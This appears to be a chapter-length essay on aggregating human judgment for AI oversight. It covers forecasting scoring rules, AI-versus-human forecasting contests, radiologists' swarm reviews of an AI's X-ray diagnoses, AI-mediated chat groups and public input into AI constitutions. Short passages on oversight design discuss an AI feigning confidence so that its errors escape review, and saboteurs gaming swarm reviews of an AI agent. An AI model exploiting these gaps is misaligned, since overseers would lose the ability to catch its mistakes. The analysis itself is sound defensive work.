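None of this scoring works for catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. If such an event happened at all, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

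Yet the 272 experts in the earlier Delphi study gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030 from just one kind of AI risk, with a much higher threshold for deaths. The difference may come from who answered, the use of a mean instead of a median, or the harms other than deaths and financial losses that the 272 could include. The format of the question can also greatly change the estimates. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events.

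To give participants an incentive on questions about distant outcomes, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards them for predicting what other participants will say. If everyone expects the others to be careful and well informed, each person's best guess at the others' answer is their own honest estimate. People who predict others well also tend to forecast near-term events well, but it is unclear whether that holds for distant events.

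The method penalizes honest answers from anyone who knows they disagree with the group. Suppose Ivy believes a risk is 20% but expects the panel's median to be 3%, and her penalty is the squared distance from that median. If she is right about the panel, her penalty is 0.0289 for answering 20% and zero for answering 3%, so she does best to hide her own estimate. If the tournament had scored its MMLU question this way, someone who was confident of the true result would have scored worse than someone who guessed that the superforecasters would give that result a 7% chance.

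In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues published a method for finding knowledge held by a minority. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted.

Suppose 100 reviewers judge whether an AI system is safe to use in a hospital. All of them have seen a good test result, but 40 know that the test was flawed. The 60 who don't know say "safe" and predict that 80% of the reviewers will agree. The 40 say "unsafe", but realise that few people have heard about the flaw and so predict that 70% will say "safe". The average prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%.

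| | "Safe" | "Unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 76% | 24% |
| Actual share | 60% | 40% |

"Unsafe" is 16 points more popular than predicted, so the method picks it, while a majority vote would have picked "safe". The people who knew more could predict that the others wouldn't know, but the others had no reason to expect so much disagreement.

This depends on people judging each other's views fairly well. If the 40 had assumed that three-quarters of the reviewers agreed with them, the average prediction for "safe" would have fallen to 58%, below its actual 60%, and "safe" would have won. Karger and colleagues found this kind of error in the people most worried about AI, who overestimated how worried others were. The method also can't recover knowledge that nobody in the group has, so it might not have corrected the 2022 forecasts.

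It is also easy to manipulate. Suppose 90 of the 100 reviewers honestly answer "safe" and correctly predict that 90% will do so. The other ten agree to answer "unsafe" and to predict that everyone else will say "safe". The average prediction for "safe" becomes 91%, just above the actual 90%, so "unsafe" wins even though only a tenth of the group chose it. Paying for accurate predictions would discourage this only slightly, because the ten reviewers' predictions are off by just ten percentage points.

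### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey in 2025 described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The panel can vote in 2030, so good answers can be rewarded. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

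These are different quantities. Jo might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel chooses the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Kim might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, although Kim thinks there is no chance of rapid progress. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

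A later question avoided the problem by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The question defined such intelligence roughly as AI that does nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree by then and, assuming that happens at all, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050.

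The answer to a question about public events can also depend on a detail of wording. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released.

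### AI forecasters against people

The most direct tests of AI forecasters are live contests, in which nobody knows the answers yet. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of bots on the same questions. It hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots and normally compares each team's median forecast.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
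|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome 50% when the Pros gave it 61%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 60.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap, −0.26, is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

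Individual Pros still have a slight edge over the bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions they shared with the bots in the spring, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Adding more bots made the team worse. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08 against the Pros, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26. As in the Good Judgment Project, selecting good forecasters helped more than enlarging the crowd.

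Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two humans came first and second in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. Each season has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the rankings.

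ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also scores AI systems on events that haven't happened yet. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Months earlier, the LEAP panel had forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on this test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI systems have not yet beaten superforecasters, but the later forecasts already look too slow.

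The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters faced a large number of questions in very little time. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for the autumn.

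Another problem is that forecasters see the current price in the half of the test that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. Two forecasters who both stay close to it will get similar scores, even if one has better judgment.

Tests on questions that have already resolved are even weaker evidence. The answer may be in the model's training data, and a search limited to articles from before a certain date can still return later ones. Since 2024, developers have cited such tests to claim that their models match superforecasters, while the Pros were still winning the live contests by wide margins.

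### What people still supply

For short-term questions about public events, an overseer can now get an AI forecast about as good as a top human's within minutes. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast that took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8, whereas hiring superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. That makes it practical to ask hundreds of questions about a planned release instead of two or three.

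Somebody still has to choose those questions and decide what would settle them. The AI systems' record also covers mainly events a few months away. One AI forecaster gave a 1% chance, and another 2.2%, to an American-Chinese treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The Astral Codex Ten writer, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, decided not to give up on it because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He admits that this looks bad, since he had just complained that other people wouldn't trust AI forecasters enough. Both positions are hard to test. The agreement between the two systems doesn't add much if they use similar underlying models.

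Overseers have particular reason to be careful with AI forecasts about AI itself. In its published instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for most world events, but it may be why the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts about AI were wrong, and a bot that follows it could repeat their mistake. Before relying on AI forecasts of AI progress, an overseer could score them separately on questions about new models' test results and compare their accuracy with that of a simple trend line.

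## Radiologists using a swarm interface to check an AI's diagnoses

Besides forecasts, overseers need checks on an AI system's individual answers. Radiologists do this when they check an AI's reading of an X-ray, and later scans and treatment usually show which reading was right. In two American hospital studies, radiologists read images together through a swarm interface from the Californian company Unanimous AI. In the first, the swarm was slightly more accurate than an average of the same doctors' private answers. Sending the AI's doubtful cases to the swarm helped much more, though all of that gain came from five patients.

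### How the swarm interface works

1. A question appears on everybody's screen, with the possible answers around the edge and a puck in the middle.
2. Each person uses a mouse to place a virtual magnet beside the puck, pulling it towards the answer they favour. The pull is strongest when the magnet is close to the puck's rim. The puck keeps moving, so anyone who stops adjusting their magnet loses influence.
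3. The software compares how people's magnets behave over time, estimates how convinced each person is, and strengthens or weakens their pull to match.
4. Everyone sees the puck move and can change direction at any moment.
5. The group's answer is the one the puck reaches. If it reaches none within the time limit, usually 60 seconds, the group has no answer.

In an early description, Rosenberg (2016) explains that the puck has mass and friction, like a real object. Pulling it towards one answer also holds it back from the others, so people can resist an answer as well as support one.

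When the question asks for a probability, the answers are ranges such as 0–5% and 5–25%. The software then works out a more exact figure by averaging the midpoints of the ranges, with these weights:

*weight of a range = (pull towards it)² / (sum of the squared pulls towards all ranges)*

Suppose a group pulls towards 5–25% with a force of 3 and towards 0–5% with a force of 2. Squaring the forces gives weights of 9/13 and 4/13, so the weighted average of the midpoints, 15% and 2.5%, is 11.2%. Without squaring, the average would be 10%, so squaring favours the stronger side.

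That formula is public, but the rule for judging conviction in step 3 is not. *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (Shah, Astuto Arouche Nunes and colleagues, 2022) lists some of the factors the algorithm uses, including people's first preferences, how consistent they are and how convinced they seem, but describes the algorithm as proprietary. An overseer therefore can't check how much extra influence a person gains by pulling steadily.

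The company has published data on people's movements in more than 350 swarms. Willcox, Rosenberg and Domnauer used some of it in *Analysis of Human Behaviors in Real-Time Swarms* to study ten groups of just over 20 people rating the importance of various school subjects. Participants spent about 80% of the time pulling for their first choice, but 44% switched at least once, usually towards the median of the group's opening choices. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether switching made anyone more accurate.

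### Fifty chest X-rays

According to Radiology Today, Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI took the idea to radiologists after hearing that some feared AI would replace them. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues then tested it on 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke, in groups of seven and six (*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, 2019). Both groups read the same 50 chest X-rays, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. For each X-ray, every radiologist first privately estimated the probability of pneumonia, and the group then answered as a swarm. The radiologists were anonymous to one another and couldn't talk.

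| Method | Pneumonia cases found (of 20) | Other patients cleared (of 30) | Right (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of group A's private probabilities | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| Group A's swarm | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Average of group B's private probabilities | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Group B's swarm | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| CheXMax, an AI model | 18 | 23 | 41 |

The typical radiologist got 37 right in group A and 39 in group B, so each swarm did better than most of its members. But each swarm got only two more X-rays right than the average of its members' answers did. Even if a swarm changed only those two diagnoses, both changes would be correct by chance a quarter of the time. Across both groups, the swarms got 84 out of 100 right and the averages got 80. The paper reports that difference as statistically significant, but the 100 diagnoses cover only 50 patients, and an X-ray that is hard for one group is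 probably hard for the other.

The radiologists also always studied each image once before judging it as a swarm, so some might have corrected themselves on a second look without seeing what anyone else thought. A control group that read every image twice, alone, would have separated the effect of a second look from the effect of the swarm.

Four of the 19 authors worked for Unanimous AI. Patel and colleagues state that the other 15 controlled the methods, analysis and results, that no company paid specifically for the study, and that the US National Science Foundation partly funded it. The source code is restricted.

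### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

CheXMax and the swarms made different mistakes. The AI missed two cases of pneumonia and raised seven false alarms, while each swarm missed six cases and raised two false alarms. Patel and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, keeping the AI's diagnosis when its confidence was high and using the swarm's otherwise.

CheXMax diagnosed pneumonia when its estimated probability was above about 4%, a threshold its developers had set using other images. Patel and colleagues classed probabilities from 2.5% to 5.5% as low confidence, which covered 20 of the 50 X-rays. They calculated the combined result afterwards from the swarms' existing answers, so the radiologists never saw the AI's diagnoses.

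Accuracy rose from 82% to 91% according to the paper's table, or 92% according to its text. The counts support the table. Across the two swarms there were 100 diagnoses, and the AI alone got 82 right. The swarms overruled it 11 times, 10 times correctly and once wrongly, which gives 82 + 10 − 1 = 91 correct diagnoses.

The published counts also make it possible to work out which errors disappeared:

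| The AI's diagnosis | X-rays | Errors by the AI alone | Errors after the swarm's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, low confidence | 7 | 5 | 0 with one swarm, 1 with the other |
| No pneumonia, low confidence | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| High confidence either way | 30 | 2 | 2 (the swarm did not check these) |

The whole improvement came from both swarms correcting the five false alarms in the top row. Both swarms shared the AI's errors in the second row, where they missed the same two cases of pneumonia.

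The doctors may not have needed a swarm to correct the AI's false alarms. Averaging their private probabilities produced five false alarms in 60 readings of patients without pneumonia, compared with the swarms' four, so the average would probably have corrected most of the same mistakes. Patel and colleagues didn't report results for the AI combined with the average. They concede that a swarm may not be necessary in practice for a task as simple as spotting pneumonia. Each session lasted two hours, and reading the 50 X-rays took 26 hours of radiologists' time in total.

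Patel and colleagues chose the limits of 2.5% and 5.5% by judgment, calling the range between them a "fair low-confidence band". They also tried sending different shares of the X-rays to the swarm, starting with those closest to the AI's threshold. Accuracy was 90% when they sent 14% of the images, stayed between 88% and 92% when they sent 16% to 32%, and fell to 84%, the swarm's accuracy on its own, when they sent them all. So the exact limits don't matter much for these patients. But every version used the same 50 X-rays, so the gain in accuracy could be much smaller at another hospital.

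CheXMax dates from 2019, so its accuracy doesn't show what AI can do now. Sending uncertain cases to people could still suit other kinds of oversight, such as checking an AI agent's activity logs, because people would spend their time on the cases where they are most likely to help. This approach depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. If the AI is confident in its mistakes, or has learned to appear confident, those mistakes won't be sent to reviewers.

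An overseer can guard against this by also checking a random sample of the confident cases. In the Stanford and Duke study, a random ten of the 30 confident diagnoses would have had a 56% chance of including at least one of the two errors. Not telling reviewers which cases had low AI confidence would also help, since knowing this might change their judgments.

### Thirty-six knees

Shah and colleagues, all from the University of California, San Francisco, used the company's platform for a harder task. Three attendings (fully qualified specialists) looked for damage to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee, on 36 scans. At least 15 days later, they read the same scans again as a swarm. Surgeons' findings from inside each knee served as the correct answers.

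| Three attendings | Damaged knees found (of 21) | Normal knees cleared (of 15) | Right (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 21 (100%) | 2 (13%) | 23 |
| Most confident person's answer | 20 (95%) | 5 (33%) | 25 |
| Swarm | 19 (90%) | 8 (53%) | 27 |

Specificity (the share of normal knees correctly cleared) rose from 13% to 53%, a difference of only six knees. The swarm also missed two damaged knees that the majority vote had caught. If those eight were the only changes, and each change was as likely to be wrong as right, a result at least this good would happen about 14% of the time. Shah and colleagues accept that the study was too small to show a statistically significant improvement over majority voting.

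Part of the change may be that the radiologists were more willing to call a knee normal when working as a swarm. They reported damage in 34 of the 36 knees by majority vote and in 26 as a swarm. This can't easily explain the whole change, because reclassifying eight of the 34 knees at random would correctly label about three as normal, not six. But the study didn't test a simpler rule, such as reporting damage only when all three attendings agree, which might also have identified more of the normal knees.

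Trainees showed a similar pattern. The majority vote of five residents cleared none of the 15 normal knees, while their swarm cleared five but missed one damaged knee. A swarm of three of the residents cleared three normal knees and missed no damaged ones. The five-person swarm ran out of time on one scan without agreeing.

The absolute scores are low partly because the doctors saw only one series of images from each scan, without the patient's notes. The right answers were also less certain than in the X-ray study. Fifteen knees were normal according to the surgeons' notes, but the most senior attending classed only eight as normal.

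### A student's test of the slider version

Most research on swarm interfaces comes from Unanimous AI or includes its staff. One exception is *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam by Magoulas (2023), although the company supplied the platform and trained him to use it. He asked 48 friends, relatives and acquaintances ten questions, such as what percentage of the world's population is left-handed. Each person answered by moving a slider instead of a magnet. They had 25 seconds to answer alone, then another 25 to revise their answer while watching everyone else's sliders move.

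The error of the group's average fell on five questions, rose on four and stayed the same on one. Over all ten, it fell from 9.9 percentage points to 9.0. Most of the net gain came from one question about the British Empire, on which the average guess moved from 40% to 32% and the correct answer was 23%. Magoulas found that three of the five improvements were statistically significant and none of the four increases in error were. But all 48 people belonged to one group and influenced one another, so each question provides only one group answer, and five improvements against four increases in error are very little evidence of an advantage.

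One increase in error seems to come from the software's requirement that participants move their slider at least two points for an answer to count. Asked how much of the planet is covered by water, they began with an average of 71%, the correct answer. Eighteen of the 48 then moved exactly two points, and the average rose to 73%. Individual error on that question still fell from 7.7 points to 5.5 even as the group's average became less accurate, as happened in some of the earlier experiments on social influence.

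### Small chat groups linked by AI agents

People moving a puck together can't use it to explain their reasons. In 2023 Unanimous AI introduced "conversational swarms" to address this, and now sells them as a platform called Thinkscape. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. The software divides a large group into rooms of about five people, because bigger conversations leave each person too little time to speak. An AI agent in each room summarises the arguments made there, and agents in other rooms repeat them in the first person, as if the agents were participants.

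A later version also tracks which arguments each room has heard and sends it the new one most likely to challenge its current view. A language model reads everything participants write, estimates how strongly each participant supports each answer, and combines these estimates into the group's answer, so nobody has to vote.

The 2024 study, by three company employees and a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, compared this procedure with a survey of the same people. For 11 weeks, groups of 25 to 30 fans chose players for a fantasy American football contest within a fixed budget. They first chose alone in the survey and then discussed the choice on Thinkscape. The teams chosen after discussion averaged 86.8 points, compared with 74.2 for teams made up of the survey's most popular choices. The players chosen by the two methods were equally good in 40 of 55 cases, and the Thinkscape choice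 was better in 13 of the other 15.

That is a sizeable advantage, but the survey was a weak baseline. Picking the most popular player for each position doesn't produce a plan for spending the budget, and the teams chosen this way scored slightly lower than the median participant's own. People in ordinary chat rooms might also have planned better teams than the survey produced, and without that comparison, the result doesn't show whether the AI agents helped.

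*Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups* (Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on basketball. Groups of 25 to 30 fans had five minutes to predict whether a team would beat the "spread", a handicap that bookmakers set so that bets on either team are about equally likely to win. The groups considered 56 games, and Unanimous AI dropped six as too close to call. The groups got 31 of the remaining 50 right, or 62%. *New Study*, an announcement on the company's website, compares this with 55% for Polymarket and presents it as evidence that small connected groups can beat large markets.

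Fifty coin tosses produce 31 or more heads about 6% of the time, so the groups may have had no skill at all. The comparison with Polymarket is weaker still. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

*√(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.55 × 0.45/50) = 0.098*

or about 10 percentage points, which is more than the 7-point gap. Both sides predicted the same games, so the true figure could be somewhat smaller, but the gap amounts to only three or four games.

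The market's reported score of 54.8% is also odd, because no whole number of correct picks out of 50 games gives that percentage. The paper counted Polymarket as picking whichever team attracted more contracts. But a contract on either side cost about 50 cents, which implied that each game was close to even, as an accurate market's price should if the spread makes games even. A fairer test would use the market's probabilities. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) found that Polymarket's prices on which team would win basketball games closely matched how often the teams won.

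The paper's statistical test against Polymarket left out the 12 games the groups discussed least. On the other 38, the groups were right 68% of the time, but even there their lead over Polymarket wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.062). Participants also made private predictions before each discussion, so the groups could have been compared with a simple majority vote. The paper compares them only with individuals, who averaged 52%.

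An earlier baseball study has a similar problem. In *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) emphasise that groups were right on 78% of the 27 games they predicted with high confidence. The groups were right on 41% of the 32 low-confidence games, so they got about 34 of the 59 games right overall. The bookmakers' odds implied about 32.

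The company's best-designed study, *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026), tested something slightly different. It randomly gave half of its small groups an AI agent that searched the web during the discussion and offered relevant facts. Groups with the agent picked the winner of baseball games 76% of the time, compared with 60% for groups without it (p = 0.05). When groups predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure, they were right 41% of the time with the agent and 45% without. Several groups predicted each game, so one surprising result could affect many predictions. The agent also had unrestricted web access and could have found expert predictions, so the improvement may have come from better information rather than better discussion.

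### A saboteur or a persuasive wrong majority

None of these experiments included a planted saboteur or a persuasive majority that was wrong, so how a group would handle either can only be inferred from the interface's design.

Suppose seven reviewers must decide whether an AI agent broke a rule. Four think it did and two think it didn't. The seventh, Lena, wants the agent cleared whatever the evidence. In a vote, she loses four to three. In a swarm, the software looks for signs of conviction, and Lena can pull hard without wavering because she has already decided, while honest reviewers hesitate. If the software gave her more than twice the weight of each other reviewer, her side would win. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the software would give her that much weight.

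When opinion is closely divided, a determined person may be able to keep the puck from reaching any answer before time runs out. If the organisers treat "no answer" as permission to continue, she can get what she wants without winning. A safer rule would send every deadlocked case to another group or to a longer review.

Switching probably makes it harder for a lone saboteur to sway the group, because participants in Willcox and colleagues' study mostly moved towards the group's initial position. But this protects the opening majority even when it is wrong. If a misleading test result had convinced five of the seven reviewers, the other two would see the puck move away from their answer within seconds. They would have less than a minute to hold out and no way to explain their reasons, which a Delphi panel would let them write down.

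Swarms may have one advantage over a vote, since a few people who know the answer can pull harder than those who are guessing. This helps only if people who pull steadily tend to be right, which the earlier experiments on discussion don't establish.

An easy safeguard is to collect private answers first, as both hospital studies did, and compare their average with the swarm's answer. A large difference identifies cases in which interaction changed the result, though it doesn't show which answer is right. Organisers could then check the recorded movements to see whether one person forced the change.

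Conversational swarms let people challenge a claim, but they also help false claims spread. If the groups were separate, a false claim would stay in one room, as Dan's estimate did in the earlier example. In a swarm, an AI agent may pass it to every other room, where people can't question the person who made it. The software prioritises arguments that people in a room haven't heard and that contradict their current view, which a saboteur could exploit. The same feature would spread a correct warning that might otherwise have stayed in one room.

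Whoever controls the AI agents has more influence than any participant. The agents summarise each argument, and other software selects where to send it and rates how convinced each person sounds. If the group's task is to judge an AI system, the agents shouldn't run on that system or a close relative of it. The organisers should also keep the original messages so that someone can check what the agents left out. At the end, they should ask people to vote privately instead of relying on a language model to infer their views.

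## Public deliberation on how AI models should behave

Surgeons could tell the radiologists which knees were damaged, but nobody can look up whether a chatbot should voice political opinions. Developers mostly settle such questions themselves. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to do part of the job. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they turned the answers into rules and trained a language model on them, as far as they know for the first time. (This is a different Huang from the one in the Arena study.)

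### From suggestions to a constitution

The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains a model to prefer answers that fit them. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter produced poor data. That spring, 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

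Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After voting on 30 statements, they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then took four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
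2. They ranked these by a Polis score and kept the best until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
3. They merged statements that made the same point.
4. They reworded the results as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Each step involved judgment. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way to report anything. An AI agent with an email account can, so removing the statement today would exclude a real policy question. Nobody asked participants what the model should do when two principles conflict, and the constitution left that to the model.

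### How Polis scores a statement

Polis first sorts voters into groups. It places people on a two-dimensional map, with those who vote alike close together, then groups them using k-means clustering. This standard method assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Here it produced groups of 708 and 386, a total of 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants reported.

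A statement's score is the product of the groups' agreement rates:

*score = (share of group A's votes that agree) × (share of group B's votes that agree) × …*

Suppose there are two groups, of 900 and 100 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 90% | 20% | 83% | 0.18 |
| Second statement | 70% | 65% | 69.5% | 0.46 |

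The first statement is more popular, but Polis ranks the second far higher because both groups accept it. In *Group Informed Consensus*, the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents the score as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, since even a small group can block a statement if it is united.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring avoids this problem only for minorities that Polis places in their own group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants are blind and all reject a statement that would make a chatbot harder for them to use, while everyone else accepts it. If the 50 vote like the other participants on everything else, Polis spreads them evenly across two groups. Agreement is then 95% in each group, and the statement scores 0.90.

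The agreement a statement needs also depends on the number of groups. The lowest score that got a statement into the public constitution was 0.723. With two equally favourable groups, reaching that score takes 85% agreement in each, but with three it would take 90%. A "pass" lowers a statement's score as much as a "disagree" does.

Some statements near the cut-off were included or excluded by chance. Each participant voted on only a fraction of the statements, so a typical statement received at most about 140 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If the true agreement rate was 85% in both groups, random variation in who voted would typically move a statement's score up or down by about 0.05.

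### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
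|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use a chess-style scale, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. (The paper's table labels the bottom row "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning, but the text discusses harmlessness.) On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

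The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, whether liberal or conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong views may want an AI that keeps out of politics, so a model can follow the public's rules and reflect the public's opinions less closely. The public's model answered questions of fact more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

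None of this establishes that the model obeyed its constitution, which Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of. Two of them also wrote prompts specifically to bring out differences between the models. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. The researchers also trained only one model on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

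### Letting people discuss the question first

Polis participants could read one another's statements but couldn't reply to them. A deliberative poll adds discussion. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a community forum for Meta on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. They met by video, using software that managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet participants to speak and intervened if anyone was rude. A control group of 1,108 people took the same two surveys as the participants but did not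 deliberate.

| Share who agreed, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| They should do so if the user is informed and can delete the history | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| They should say they are bots in every answer | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
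| AI has a positive impact | 78% → 82% | 56% → 61% | 66% → 75% | 50% → 54% |

The changes in opinion at Meta's event look more like learning than persuasion in one direction. The bottom row could suggest that the event made people favour AI, but support for using conversations without telling users fell in every country, which hardly suits a company that personalises its products. American participants also became 12 points more likely to agree that chatbots copy biases in their training data. Still, a briefing can be balanced on each proposal and leave out the proposals a company would least like to hear.

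The control group is less useful than its size suggests because only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls completed their second survey. If the two groups' opinions changed differently, part of the difference could be due to who took part.

### Discussion through an AI mediator

A weekend of video calls is expensive, and it is hard to run for very large groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a cheaper method on 5,734 people in Britain, using an AI system called the Habermas Machine. The participants never spoke to each other. A later paper by some of the same researchers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, sets out the procedure:

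1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The software combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts.
4. The participants rank the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
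5. The system revises the statement, the participants rank the new drafts, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question took about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The human mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group, as Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports, so the result doesn't show that the AI would outperform a professional mediator.

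Groups were less divided afterwards, and the results were similar in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population. But a critique in Communications of the ACM points out that the experiment didn't measure whether people understood or respected their opponents any better, so the AI may only have found wording that everyone could accept. Participants also rated the AI's statements as less biased than the human ones. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that this trust may come from misunderstanding how the designers' choices affect the outcome.

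The 2026 paper suggests extending the method to 1,000 people by seating them at 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with the tables' statements. Small groups can keep one dominant speaker from swaying the whole crowd, as in the experiments on estimation, but they can also lose a minority's view. If 30% of the public holds a view, its supporters will be a majority at only about five of 100 randomly filled tables. If each table's statement follows its majority, the view could easily disappear in the next round.

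### What accuracy can mean here

The panel's answer can't be checked against an outcome, so a reasonable standard is whether it is close to what the whole public would say if everyone had time to study the question. That depends on who took part, how well they understood the issue, and whether their answer would last.

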